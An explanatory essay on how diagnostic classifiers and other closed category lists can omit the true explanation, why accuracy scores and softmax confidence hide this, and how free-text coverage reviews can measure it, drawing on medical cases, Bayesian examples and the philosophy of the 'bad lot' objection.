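# When an AI system's categories leave out the true explanation, and how to test for it

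## How a fixed set of categories can leave out the true explanation

Automated diagnosis programs usually take a patient's record (symptoms, test results, perhaps an image) and return one or more names from a list that people drew up beforehand. When a patient has a disease that is not on the list, the program still returns a name, generally that of the listed disease the patient's case most resembles. The people who check its work often use the same list. This problem arises wherever a system sorts cases into categories fixed in advance, though most of the worked examples come from medicine.

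*Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) gives a hypothetical example of a diagnostic model trained on a community health centre's records. Some patients who come in with a cough and shortness of breath have lung cancer, but telling it from more common causes requires a computerised tomography (CT) scanner, which the centre cannot afford. Clinicians therefore record these patients as having asthma or pneumonia, and a model trained on the records learns only two diseases from a population that has three.

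Real medical records contain similar cases. Bogere, Bongomin and colleagues (2022), in *A 10-year retrospective study of lung cancer in Uganda*, reviewed the files of 207 patients with a tissue diagnosis of lung cancer at the Uganda Cancer Institute. Doctors had first treated 48 of them (23.2%) for tuberculosis, for a median of 12 weeks. These patients took 40 weeks from first symptom to reach the institute, compared with 24 for the others. The files leave out people with lung cancer who died while a clinic still had them registered as tuberculosis patients, so the true share could well be higher. In Malawi, the interview study *Health seeking for chronic lung disease in central Malawi* found that health workers tested for tuberculosis first and often gave antibiotics for presumed pneumonia. Some patients were diagnosed with a condition such as asthma only after referral to a central hospital.

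The health centre's measurement ontology is everything it can record and name: the variables it measures, the diagnoses it can enter, and the rules that link them. Its schema is only the set of diagnoses. For a trained classifier, the schema is the list of labels. If the schema contains only asthma and pneumonia, lung cancer is a missing category, which is an explanation that is true of some cases but that the schema cannot express. The patient with lung cancer is an unlisted case. An evaluator scores the model by comparing its output with a reference label, the answer she treats as correct. If she takes that label from the centre's records, it will also be "asthma" or "pneumonia".

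A closed-set system assumes that every case belongs to a listed category. *MedTric* (Saha, Garain and colleagues, 2023) states this assumption explicitly when it defines how to score a diagnostic program. It starts from a fixed, finite set of possible diagnoses, A. Each patient's reference label and the program's prediction are both subsets of A, and the score depends on how the two overlap. If A contains only asthma and pneumonia, no reference label can record that a patient has cancer. The empty subset means only that the patient has neither listed disease, which is also true of a healthy person.

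An open-set system allows for cases that belong to no listed category. *Open Set Medical Diagnosis* (2019) divides diseases into those within the model's scope and those that appear only at test time, and adds "none of the above" as a possible answer. A catch-all is the hypothesis that no listed category is correct, given its own probability.

Adding a catch-all can change which explanation looks most probable. Suppose that a patient's combination of findings occurs in 1 of every 1,000 people with asthma and 1 of every 100,000 with pneumonia, and that the two diseases are equally common. Bayes' rule weighs each explanation by how common it is and how well it predicts the findings. If these are the only two options, it gives asthma a probability of 99%, even though the findings are very odd for asthma, because the two probabilities must add up to one and pneumonia fits even worse. If 5% of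 the initial probability is instead reserved for the catch-all, and the findings occur in 1 of every 50 patients who have something else, asthma drops to 32% and the catch-all rises to 68%. The 1 in 50 figure is hard to estimate, however, because nobody can say with much confidence how unlisted diseases present.

### Four kinds of omission

The simplest omission is a disease missing from the list. In February and March 2020, the American edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the World Health Organization's code list, had no entry for COVID-19. *ICD-10-CM Interim Coding Guidance for COVID-19* (2020), from the US public health agency CDC, instructed coders to enter a confirmed COVID-19 pneumonia as "Other viral pneumonia" plus a code for "Other coronavirus".

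A schema can also merge two conditions under one label. *Deep Hiearchical Multi-Label Classification Applied to Chest X-Ray Abnormality Taxonomies* (2020) includes the label "Pleural Abnormality". If an annotator records only that label, nobody can tell afterwards whether the lining of the lung had scarred, fluid had collected around the lung, or both. Scarring and fluid are then hidden subclasses, which are distinct groups of cases inside a larger category. A model can do well on one subclass and badly on another, as with collapsed lungs that already have a chest drain and those that don't.

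Sometimes the categories omit the true explanation because it depends on a variable that nobody measures. A conventional pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen by shining light through a finger, cannot distinguish haemoglobin carrying oxygen from haemoglobin carrying carbon monoxide. According to the review *Pulse Oximetry*, a patient with carbon monoxide poisoning can therefore have a normal reading despite a life-threatening lack of oxygen.

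Lastly, a category may be based on a sign when the cause is what matters. The *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), a competition for chest X-ray classifiers, includes "Alveolar Pattern" among its 30 labels. This label describes how an X-ray looks, and pus, blood or water in the air sacs can all produce that appearance. Guidelines that classify heart attacks by whether the ST segment of the electrocardiogram is raised have the same problem, because an artery can close without raising it.

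One omission can cause another. The health centre had no scanner, so its list left out a disease. Missing categories also differ in when their cases first appear. COVID-19 was new, so a model trained in 2019 had never encountered a case, whereas the lung cancers were in the training data from the start. Zhang and colleagues stress that this distinguishes their problem from most research on unfamiliar classes, which assumes that such classes first appear at test time.

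### Other faults that look the same

If a faultless clinician choosing from the same list could have entered the right answer, the category was not missing and the error has another cause.

In an ordinary diagnostic error, the doctor could have chosen the correct category. Hogan and Ceusters (2016), in *Diagnosis, misdiagnosis, lucky guess, hearsay, and more*, describe a man with type 2 diabetes who falls ill on holiday and sees a doctor who has no access to his records. She concludes that he has type 1, although she could also have diagnosed type 2.

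Noisy labels are errors of this sort in the reference labels. In *Machine-Learned Codes from EHR Data Predict Hard Outcomes*, Yin, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 894,154 outpatient visits by US veterans to estimate the probability of each of 200 blocks of ICD codes. These estimates predicted death or rehospitalisation within 90 days better than the blocks that people had assigned. Part of that advantage may arise because probabilities carry more information than codes that are either present or absent. But the researchers also reviewed records by hand, at the coarser level of ICD chapters, and judged the models' assignments better there too. So a model can correct some of the noise in its labels, but these models could do so only within the same 200 blocks and could not propose a new one.

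With missing data, the record has a field for the CT result but this patient's is blank, whereas the health centre's record has no such field. A change in the patient population is also a different problem, because the list still covers the diseases even if they become more common or rarer, or look different on new equipment. In 2026, the CXR-LT competition moved to PadChest, a Spanish collection of X-rays that *Handling Supervision Scarcity in Chest X-ray Classification* (2026) describes as bringing different patients, imaging protocols and annotation habits. A model could lose accuracy after such a move even if its list included every relevant finding.

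Any of these faults might show up as a group of "asthma" patients who fail to improve, and the model's confidence is a poor guide to which fault is responsible. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model will be unsure both about patients from an unknown class and about patients from a known class whose measurements give too little information, and that the two groups are hard to separate. A system that uses abstention, declining to choose any listed answer when it is unsure, will therefore also decline to classify many people with ordinary asthma and poor records. This is why Zhang and colleagues build their method on acquiring new measurements.

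A stronger clue that a category is missing is a structured residual, meaning errors or poor fit that recur in a recognisable group of cases and don't look like noise. Random recording errors would be scattered across a patient register, so if thirty patients did not respond to an inhaler and had all been losing weight, the pattern would need another explanation. That explanation may not be a missing category, because a faulty instrument or a clerk's consistent habit can also produce a pattern.

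### Whether a list can be wrong

Some readers will object that categories are conventions, drawn up for convenience, and so cannot be false. The history of medical classification gives this view some support. In *Rare diseases in ICD11*, Aymé, Bellet and Rath (2015) say that nobody can establish the exact number of rare diseases, because it depends on the threshold for rarity and on what counts as a clinical entity. They also explain that the tenth edition of the ICD gives each disease a single place, even if it affects several organs, to avoid counting anything twice. A different committee could have chosen differently without making a mistake.

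Whether a schema is complete depends on the question it is used to answer. In a clinic, that question is which treatment would help. *Disease Labeling via Machine Learning* (2019) similarly treats the label as a step toward the ultimate goal of diagnosis, which is deciding on the right actions for the patient. By that standard, a schema is incomplete when it gives the same label to patients who need different treatments and offers no other way to tell them apart.

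Suppose a register lists 100 people under "asthma". Ninety have narrowed airways and ten have tumours. An inhaler helps 80% of those with narrowed airways and none of those with tumours, so it helps 72% of the people on the register. Someone could define "asthma" to cover both conditions without saying anything false, but 72% would still be too low for the people with narrowed airways and far too high for those with tumours. Anyone who wants better predictions has to distinguish the two conditions, whatever they are called.

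The reply has limits, because different purposes need different categories. Aymé and colleagues describe plans for the eleventh edition of the ICD that include separate simplified lists for mortality and morbidity statistics, for primary care in rich and in poor settings, and for several specialties. Saha and colleagues note that some diagnoses have similar treatments and outcomes. A schema that merges them may work well for a prescriber but be useless to someone studying causes.

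Adding "lung cancer" to the health centre's list would not make it complete for every purpose either. At the Uganda Cancer Institute, 72 patients received biological therapy, nearly always erlotinib, which acts on the EGFR pathway, a growth signal in cells. The institute had EGFR mutation results for six patients in the whole study. "Lung cancer" is too coarse a category for an oncologist deciding whether to use erlotinib, though it was not too coarse in this respect before such drugs existed. Anyone who claims that a category is missing therefore has to state which question it is needed to answer. Two people with different questions can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the category is missing.

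### Where the lists come from

Engineers usually take over an existing schema rather than design one around the decision their system will support. Hospitals, for example, use ICD codes for billing, and the ICD is mainly a statistical tool. Aymé and colleagues found that, of the 6,954 rare diseases in the European database Orphanet in January 2015, 355 had their own code in the ICD's tenth edition and another 162 corresponded to a set of codes, about 7% in all. The eleventh edition gave some 5,400 an identifier, though its editors kept the old categories as far as they could for continuity. The later German paper *Pareto-principle in rare disease education* still reports no specific code for most rare diseases in Germany's version of the tenth edition. A model trained to predict these codes therefore has no specific code to output for most of them.

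*CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of chest X-ray findings that grew from 14 labels to 26 and then 45, and cites an estimate that there are more than 4,500 distinct radiological findings. For the last expansion, the researchers took candidates from an existing dataset and a professional glossary of imaging terms, kept those that occurred often enough for reliable evaluation, and used a text-analysis program to extract them from radiologists' reports. A finding could therefore be included only if radiologists had recorded it in words the program recognised and enough patients had it. The work required to label findings by hand explains much of this. The training set had 258,871 automatically labelled images, while the manual check took six annotators and covered 406 reports and 26 findings.

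Expanding the list to 26 findings also exposed a flaw in the "No Finding" label. The label had meant that none of the original 14 findings was present, so an X-ray with that label could show any of the 12 findings added later. Lin and colleagues replaced it with "Normal", for reports that mention no disease or abnormality of the heart and lungs.

The 2026 competition kept 20 labels from earlier editions to keep results comparable, and added ten. *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) explains that radiologists labeled the development and test images by looking at them, while most of the training labels still come from reports. Reading the images directly should make the reference labels more accurate, but a finding missing from the list still has no label.

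A system trained on labelled records inherits the list of categories along with the labels. During training, a classifier is penalized whenever its output differs from the recorded label. If a lung cancer patient is recorded as having asthma, the classifier is penalized for any answer except "asthma", and more records from the same centre will not correct this error.

The network's internals may still carry distinctions that its outputs cannot express. A typical image classifier converts a picture into a long list of numbers, its features, and then computes one score per label from them. The scores are z = Wh, where h holds the features and W has one row of weights for each label. Features usually far outnumber labels, so two images can differ in h and still receive identical scores. One task in the 2026 competition depends on distinctions carried in the features. *Handling Supervision Scarcity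 in Chest X-ray Classification* describes it as requiring predictions for six findings without any labels or training examples of them. Success would be evidence that the features carry the relevant distinctions, but not that a model can detect a gap in its own list of labels, because the organisers name the six findings. Features are also limited by the inputs. If a tumour leaves no trace in the symptoms and tests that the health centre records, no layer of the network can contain information about it.

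## Why a high accuracy score does not show that the categories are complete

Accuracy is the share of cases in which a system's answer matches the reference label. If the answer and the label come from the same incomplete list of categories, both can be wrong about a patient and still match.

Suppose a clinic tests its diagnostic system on 1,000 patients. The system's categories include diseases A and B but not disease C, which 50 of the patients have. The clinic's doctors have recorded all 50 as A, and the system also answers A for all 50. It correctly diagnoses 910 of the other 950 patients. The evaluator counts 910 + 50 = 960 matches with the doctors' records and reports 96.0% accuracy. But the system has named the true disease of only 910 patients, so its true accuracy is 91.0%.

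The 50 mistakes raise the score a little, because the system matches the record for 95.8% of the patients with listed diseases and for 100% of those with C. A second system that gave the same answers for the 950 but answered "none of these" for every patient with C would be right about 960 patients, yet the evaluator would mark those 50 answers wrong and report 91.0%. Choosing between the systems by score would therefore mean picking the worse one.

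In general, measured accuracy exceeds true accuracy by the share of patients who have an unlisted disease, multiplied by the share of those patients for whom the system repeats the recorded label. Here that is 5% times 100%, or 5 percentage points. If the doctors had instead recorded 25 of the 50 as A and 25 as B, the system would have matched the recorded label for only half of them, and its score would have dropped to 93.5%. So the error is hardest to detect from the score when doctors mislabel the disease consistently, as one would expect if C looks a lot like A.

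Testing more patients makes the wrong figure more precise but doesn't correct it. With 1,000 patients, the usual 95% margin of error around the measured accuracy of 96.0% is about 1.2 percentage points, and with 100,000 it is about 0.12. The true accuracy lies outside both ranges. A trial at a second hospital won't reveal the error if its doctors use the same list and make the same substitution. A calibration check tests whether answers given with 97% confidence are right 97% of the time. It won't reveal the error either, because the evaluator still judges the answers against the recorded labels.

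### Probabilities that have to add up to one

A system can be very confident about the patients it gets wrong in this way. Classifiers that choose one label usually convert their scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score for label i, and the sum runs over every label on the list. Dividing by the sum, called normalisation, makes the probabilities add up to one and means that only the differences between scores matter. Scores of 3.4 and 0 give the first label a probability of 97%, and so do scores of −4.4 and −7.8. An image that fits neither label can therefore get the same confident answer as one that fits the first label well. *Deep-Precognitive Diagnosis* (Chharia, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) describes how, as a result, conventional diagnostic models put a patient with a new disease into whichever existing class has the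 highest probability.

Bayes' rule normalises in the same way. Suppose that 60% of a clinic's patients have disease A and 40% have disease B, and that finding E occurs in 2% of patients with A and 0.1% of patients with B. If we add disease C, which affects 5% of patients and produces E in 90% of them, the shares for A and B fall to 57% and 38%. The table shows the probability of each disease in a patient who has E, with and without C on the list.

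| Explanation | Chance of E | Closed list: prior × chance | Closed list: result | C added: prior × chance | C added: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.0120 | 97% | 0.57 × 0.02 = 0.0114 | 20% |
| B | 0.001 | 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004 | 3% | 0.38 × 0.001 = 0.0004 | 1% |
| C | 0.9 | not listed | | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0450 | 79% |
| Total, P(E) | | 0.0124 | 100% | 0.0568 | 100% |

A remains 30 times as probable as B in both calculations. Its 97% came from having no other competitor.

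The closed list's total, 0.0124, is the probability of seeing E if A and B are the only diseases. That implies about 12 patients with E in every 1,000, whereas the longer list implies 57. A clinic that counted 57 would have good reason to doubt the closed list. But Bayes' rule divides by 0.0124 to get the final probabilities, and a doctor who sees only "A, 97%" cannot recover that total. Softmax also removes it. The scores of −4.4 and −7.8 are the natural logarithms of 0.0120 and 0.0004, so applying softmax to them is the same as applying Bayes' rule, and the sum it divides by is 0.0124. In most trained classifiers, that sum isn't the probability of the evidence, because training fixes only the differences between scores.

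The warning is also easy to misread, because any detailed record is improbable. If a clinic notes ten unrelated yes-or-no findings, each present in half of its patients, every possible combination has a probability of about 0.001, including the combinations of patients with nothing unusual about them. A figure like 0.0124 is informative only if someone compares it with how often E actually occurs.

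Even that comparison fails if the clinic estimated its probabilities from its own records and had been recording patients with C as having A. E would then appear in about 9% of the patients recorded as having A, and the closed list would predict E as often as it occurs. The probability of A for a patient with E would rise to 99%. The count of patients with E can reveal C only if C is new, or if the clinic knows from another source how often A produces E.

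### Reserving probability for "something else"

A catch-all category can complete the list, but nobody knows how probable the data are under it, because only a well-defined hypothesis gives the data a probability. The statisticians George Barnard and Leonard Savage argued about this in an exchange published in 1962 and reprinted in *G.A. Barnard's 105th Birthday* (2020). Barnard objected that probabilities add up to one only if the list covers every possibility, and that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Savage replied that one can always complete the list with "something else", although he conceded that the probability of any particular observation under that heading would be vague. Barnard answered by asking how probable it is that a penny lands heads if the truth is "something else".

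The clinic's example shows how much depends on this unknown number. Suppose the clinic replaces C with a catch-all that has the same 5% prior, and tries several values for the chance that it produces E:

| Assumed chance of E under "something else" | Probability of "something else" | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 79% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 93% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 96% |

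The clinic has no data to choose between the rows. Ignoring the catch-all isn't safe even when its prior is very small, as Savage thought it usually would be. With a prior of only 1% and a 0.9 chance of producing E, "something else" still has a 42% probability once E is observed.

Dennis Lindley, another participant, thought Barnard's objection was irrelevant. He said that a probability is always conditional on the hypotheses people have suggested, and that statisticians can add a new one when somebody proposes it. Barnard replied that probabilities conditional on different lists are not comparable. A 97% from a program that covers two diseases does not justify the same treatment as a 97% from one that covers two hundred. He preferred to report likelihoods. E is 20 times as probable under A as under B, and adding hypotheses to the list does not change that. Barnard acknowledged that a likelihood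 cannot give the odds on A against everything else, which a doctor usually wants to know before starting treatment.

Savage also gave an example of a question that leaves out alternatives. Someone who asks for the melting point of californium assumes that it has one, but it might turn straight from solid to gas or soften gradually like glass. A statistician can apply Bayes' theorem to the thermometer reading and get a valid probability distribution over melting points, but only by assuming that there is one, so the calculation doesn't consider the possibility that californium has none.

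Some diagnostic networks include a more limited device called a leak term. In a noisy-OR network, a patient can have several diseases at once, and each disease has its own independent chance of producing a given finding. The finding is absent only if all of them fail to produce it, so

P(finding) = 1 − (1 − λ₀)(1 − λ₁) … (1 − λₙ)

where λ₁ to λₙ are the chances for the diseases the patient has. The leak, λ₀, is the chance that the finding appears even if the patient has no listed disease. If asthma produces a cough with probability 0.6, pneumonia does so with probability 0.7 and the leak is 0.05, a patient with both diseases has a cough with probability 1 − 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.3, or about 0.89. Without the leak, a cough would be impossible in someone with no listed disease, so the network would have to conclude that every coughing patient had at least one.

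Leaks account well for stray findings but poorly for a missing disease, because each finding normally has its own leak and the leaks are independent. If a patient has a cough, weight loss and blood in the sputum, with leaks of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01, the network calculates a 1 in 100,000 chance of all three appearing without a listed disease. If 1 patient in 1,000 has an unlisted tumour that produces all three half the time, the combination is 50 times as common as that. The network will therefore tend to attribute the findings to a listed disease that explains them poorly.

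### Adding a hypothesis after seeing the evidence

If nobody can say what "something else" predicts, one response is to leave its probabilities open until somebody proposes a specific alternative. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop this idea by representing the catch-all with a set of probability assignments, since it has no content beyond "none of the explicitly formulated hypotheses". In the clinic's example, with its prior held at 5%, letting the chance of E under the catch-all range from 0 to 1 gives the catch-all a probability between 0 and 81%, and A between 18% and 97%. Such a wide interval reflects the uncertainty better than "A, 97%", but it gives the doctor little to act on.

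The main example is a food inspector who orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1% of its dishes and a careless one 20%. All five tests come back positive. If she initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule now gives odds of more than three million to one that the kitchen is careless. But she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated. Even a careless kitchen would produce five positives with a probability of only 0.00032, while bad strips would produce them every time. If she gives bad strips a prior of just 1%, their probability after the five tests is 98%.

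She needs no new dishes to reach this conclusion, which standard Bayesian theory has difficulty explaining because it has no procedure for adding a hypothesis to the original set, and evidence she has already taken into account is not supposed to change her probabilities again. Wenmackers and Romeijn add a second updating rule for such cases, in which the new hypothesis comes out of the catch-all and the old hypotheses keep the same probabilities relative to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a medical example, in which a newly discovered disease becomes an explicit hypothesis about what is causing patients' symptoms. The decision theorists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø derived a similar rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, from assumptions about how people's choices should change as they become aware of new possibilities.

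When C joined the list, keeping the ratios fixed lowered A from 60% to 57% and B from 40% to 38%. This is reasonable for a new disease that is not particularly related to A or B, but it is wrong for the clinic whose doctors had been recording C as A. Their records show 62% A and 38% B, so C's 5% should come entirely from A. Anyone who adds a category needs to know which categories its cases were recorded under before, and keeping the ratios fixed does not provide that information.

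Wenmackers and Romeijn report a different worry, raised by the philosopher John Earman, about taking new theories out of a catch-all. If each new theory takes part of the catch-all's remaining probability, later theories will start with smaller and smaller probabilities only because someone thought of them later. Wenmackers and Romeijn argue that their version avoids this problem because it never gives the catch-all a definite probability to use up. Both versions still require someone to think of the new hypothesis first.

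### The best of a bad lot

Doctors and scientists often accept whichever available explanation accounts best for the evidence, a way of reasoning that philosophers call inference to the best explanation. In 1989, Bas van Fraassen objected that the winner might be only the best of a bad lot. His argument has these steps:

1. People can compare only the explanations that somebody has proposed.
2. The comparison shows which of them the evidence supports most. It leaves open how well an explanation that nobody has proposed would do.
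3. To conclude that the winner is probably true, one must therefore also believe that the truth is probably among the proposed explanations.
4. There may be no reason to believe this.
5. So the fact that an explanation beats its known rivals is not enough to justify believing it.

Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen himself, stress in their 1997 reply, *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference*, that the problem would remain even if the best explanation were generally true. People would still be choosing only among the explanations they had come up with, so they would still need the extra premise.

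Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* illustrates the argument with a person who hears scratching and little footsteps in the wall and finds some cheese missing. She considers three explanations: an elaborate prank, hallucinations combined with memory loss, and cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is still very unlikely, because a mouse is a more likely explanation and she has not thought of it.

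Peter Lipton replied that the objection undermines itself. Anyone who makes it accepts that scientists can rank theories reliably, but scientists could do so only if their background theories were roughly true. Those theories came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking, so, he argued, scientists must be fairly good at proposing true theories. Dellsén thinks Lipton uses "reliable" in two senses. Scientists may reliably rank theories by how well the evidence supports them, but they don't need true background theories for this, because evidence can favour a false theory over a true one. For decades the evidence favoured fixed continents over Alfred Wegener's continental drift, and geologists who ranked the two accordingly were weighing their evidence properly. Ranking theories reliably by how close they are to the truth would require true background theories, but scientists can't do that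 kind of ranking directly. The clinic's system is reliable only in the first sense, so its ability to tell A from B is no evidence that A and B are the only candidates.

Schupbach (2014), in *Is the Bad Lot Objection Just Misguided?*, argues that the fault lies with the inputs to the inference, since even valid deductions produce false conclusions from false premises. This comparison fails because the premises in the mouse case are true (the noises are real, and the prank is the best of the three explanations), yet the conclusion is improbable. Dellsén's reply to Schupbach relies on this difference.

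*There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations* (Davey, 2024) gives a more successful reply, which accepts the objection and changes the rule. Under the new rule, someone who infers an explanation must be justified in believing that it is the best of all those easily available to her, including those she could find by asking an expert or thinking for longer. This condition deals with carelessness, as when a man finds a mess in the kitchen and blames the flatmate he is angry with, without considering the other one. She must also be justified in believing that the explanation would remain the best if inquiry freely continued, which deals with explanations that nobody could easily have found yet.

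A test can sometimes rule out explanations that nobody has imagined, by ruling out a whole class at once. Davey draws on the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who points out that a detective can rule out every suspect over six feet tall without examining them one by one. The physicist Jean Perrin reasoned similarly about Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles suspended in a liquid. He argued that if anything outside the liquid were causing the motion, the particles would move in a coordinated pattern. His experiments would almost certainly have detected such a pattern, and he found none. He could therefore reject all external causes, including those that nobody had thought of.

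Davey's repair is convincing, but he concedes van Fraassen's main point by requiring evidence about the rivals missing from the list. He also admits that evidence that meets his conditions might justify believing the explanation directly, making the inference redundant. An accuracy score meets neither condition. It comes from comparing a system's choices with labels from the same list, so it includes no result that an unlisted disease would have made improbable.

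### Explanations that nobody has thought of

Van Fraassen needed only the possibility that the truth is missing. The philosopher Kyle Stanford claims that in much of science it probably is, and he bases his claim on history. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, reconstructs his argument, which he calls the problem of unconceived alternatives, roughly as follows:

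1. Scientists often establish a theory by eliminating its rivals. This works only if they have considered all the serious ones.
2. Past scientists typically failed to think of serious alternatives to their favourite theories.
3. Present scientists are therefore probably failing to think of some too.
4. So nobody should believe today's best theories insofar as they rest on elimination.

The evidence for the second step is that scientists have repeatedly replaced their theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of mechanics, where Aristotle's theory was followed by Descartes's, then Newton's, then the modern ones. Kyle Stanford claims that the evidence available when each theory dominated also strongly supported its successors, which nobody had yet conceived. He concedes that this record is fallible evidence and proves nothing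 about any particular theory today.

Magnus's main reply is that Stanford's argument applies case by case and cannot support a general distrust of science. If one of five people in a sealed manor committed a murder and four have alibis, elimination works, and Stanford accepts this. Each case depends on whether the people ruling out alternatives had good reason to think their list was complete. Magnus adds that an alternative can become serious over time. In 1785, no available measurement could have distinguished Newton's mechanics from special relativity, because every object anyone had observed moved too slowly. But this doesn't mean that the evidence supported the two equally. By the standards of the time, relativity would have been a sceptical fantasy, and physicists would have been right to set it aside.

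Philip Kitcher's more impatient reply is that someone must first show us a rival explanation, and then we will consider whether it is serious enough to threaten our confidence. This is fair for scientists, who can consider a rival as soon as somebody describes it. But a classifier with a fixed list of categories can't output a rival explanation until its developers add it to the list and retrain the classifier.

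Clinical lists fall between the examples of the manor and mechanics. An emergency doctor deciding whether a wrist is broken has a nearly complete list. Most rare diseases have no code in the tenth edition of the ICD, so someone relying on it to classify them can tell that the list is incomplete without any induction from history. The right test is therefore Magnus's, which asks what reason anyone has to think that this particular list is complete for these patients. The impression that it is complete is a poor reason, since experiments have found that people judging a list of causes overlook what is missing from it.

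### When no analysis can reveal the missing disease

Some missing categories leave no trace in the data. Let x stand for everything the clinic observes about a patient, and suppose that patients with C show the same observations as a mixture of 60% A patients and 40% B patients:

P(x | C) = 0.6 P(x | A) + 0.4 P(x | B), for every possible x

Suppose that in one population, 57% of patients have A, 38% have B and 5% have C. In a second population, 60% have A, 40% have B and none have C. To the clinic, the patients with C in the first population look like an extra 3% with A and an extra 2% with B. Any set of observations is therefore as likely in one population as in the other, so no statistical method can tell the two apart, and taking the same measurements from more patients will not help.

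The condition is strict because it applies to combinations of findings as well as to each finding separately. Suppose A always produces both of two findings and B produces neither. If each finding occurs in 60% of patients with C, the frequencies match a 60–40 mixture of A and B. But if the two findings occur independently in C, 48% of its patients will have exactly one of them, which never happens with A or B. An analyst could therefore find C by looking at pairs of findings, but not by looking at each finding separately.

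In practice the analyst is often worse off than this, because the equation assumes that she knows how A and B present. If she learns this from records that label patients with C as A, she will count C's features as features of A, and can miss C even if it looks quite different from A. She might notice two distinct clusters among the patients recorded as A, but to conclude that they are two diseases, she would need a further assumption about how much patients with a single disease can vary.

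New measurements can overcome this limit, but the patients who need them may not receive them. Zhang and colleagues' method first separates out the patients the model is unsure about. It then tries candidate tests on a sample of patients, keeps the most informative one and retrains the model with it. But the method assumes that the original model's confident answers are correct. Zhang and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that the problem would otherwise be intractable unless someone could supply the true labels. The clinic's model gave patients with E a 97% probability of A, even though most of them had C. If the confidence threshold were 97% or lower, the method would accept the diagnosis and never send those patients for the new test.

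Philosophers have found similar limits in physics. Newton's theory makes the same predictions whether the universe is at rest or moving at a constant velocity, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so no observation could decide between the two. In response to arguments based on such cases, Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin say that two theories may match only in what the instruments of the day can detect. This is usually true in medicine. For example, a blood test can detect carbon monoxide poisoning that a conventional pulse oximeter cannot.

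A disease might also match a mixture of listed diseases on every possible test, including how its patients respond to each treatment. A doctor who only needed to choose a treatment would then lose nothing by leaving it off the list. Leaving a disease off is harmful when its patients match the mixture on everything the clinic records but would respond differently to a treatment the clinic has not tried.

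## Measuring how many real cases fall outside the list

A clinic can find out what its list of diagnoses leaves out by having doctors diagnose a sample of its patients without the list, then counting the diagnoses that the list lacks. This free-text coverage review has four steps:

1. Take consecutive cases, for example every patient who attends from 1 March until the sample is full.
2. Remove the recorded diagnosis from each file and ask experts to write down, in their own words, what explains the patient's illness. They see neither the schema nor the system's answer, and they may write "unknown".
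3. Have other people map each written diagnosis to the schema, using rules fixed beforehand.
4. Report the share of cases that map to nothing on the list, or only to "other".

The cases should be consecutive because doctors asked to choose cases will tend to pick ones they remember, and unusual patients are easier to remember. The experts also need more information than the system had. If they see only the records of a health centre without a CT scanner, they will write "asthma" for a patient with lung cancer, as the centre's staff did. Later scans, biopsies and the patient's response to treatment can correct the diagnosis, but collecting them takes time and money. If medicine has not yet recognised a disease, the experts can at best record it as unknown.

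Suppose that a clinic reviews 1,000 patients and gets these results:

| Result of the mapping | Patients |
|---|---|
| A listed diagnosis, under the same name or a synonym | 905 |
| Only a broader listed category | 30 |
| Only "other" | 25 |
| Nothing on the list | 15 |
| The experts could not name a cause | 25 |

Of the 1,000 patients, 40 (4.0%) had unlisted diseases, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points. If all 25 unexplained patients also had unlisted diseases, the share would be 6.5%, so the clinic should report both figures. It should also count the 30 patients who fit only a broader category if they need different treatment from the other people in it.

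### Why the reviewers must not see the list

The best-known evidence that a list changes what people think of comes from *Fault Trees* (1978). Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied how people judge a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car might fail to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the design and some of the results.

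One group of college students saw the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch, and gave "all other" 7.8 on average. A second group saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. The first group had assigned those three branches 39 failures in 100, so people who noticed the omission should have raised "all other" to 46.8. The second group raised it only to about 16, and assigned the remaining 30 or so to the three named branches still on the tree. A third group saw a tree without those other three branches.

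The students' instructions had even warned them that the major categories "probably don't cover all possibilities". So telling reviewers that a list may be incomplete is a weak substitute for hiding the list from them. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall.

Expertise is a weak substitute too. When the researchers repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience, the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, found that knowledge helped more. People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully for the omissions.

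Psychologists have disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes the tree doesn't mention (availability), be unsure what belongs under "all other" (ambiguity), or trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important (credibility). A reviewer who never sees the list can't misinterpret its "other" box or trust the list too much. She can still forget a disease, but not because the list drew her attention to different ones.

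Doctors show the same tendency when they diagnose patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford a short description of a 22-year-old woman with 12 hours of pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the probability of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half were also given appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease as named options. All the doctors knew that the patient had only one condition and their figures should add up to 100%.

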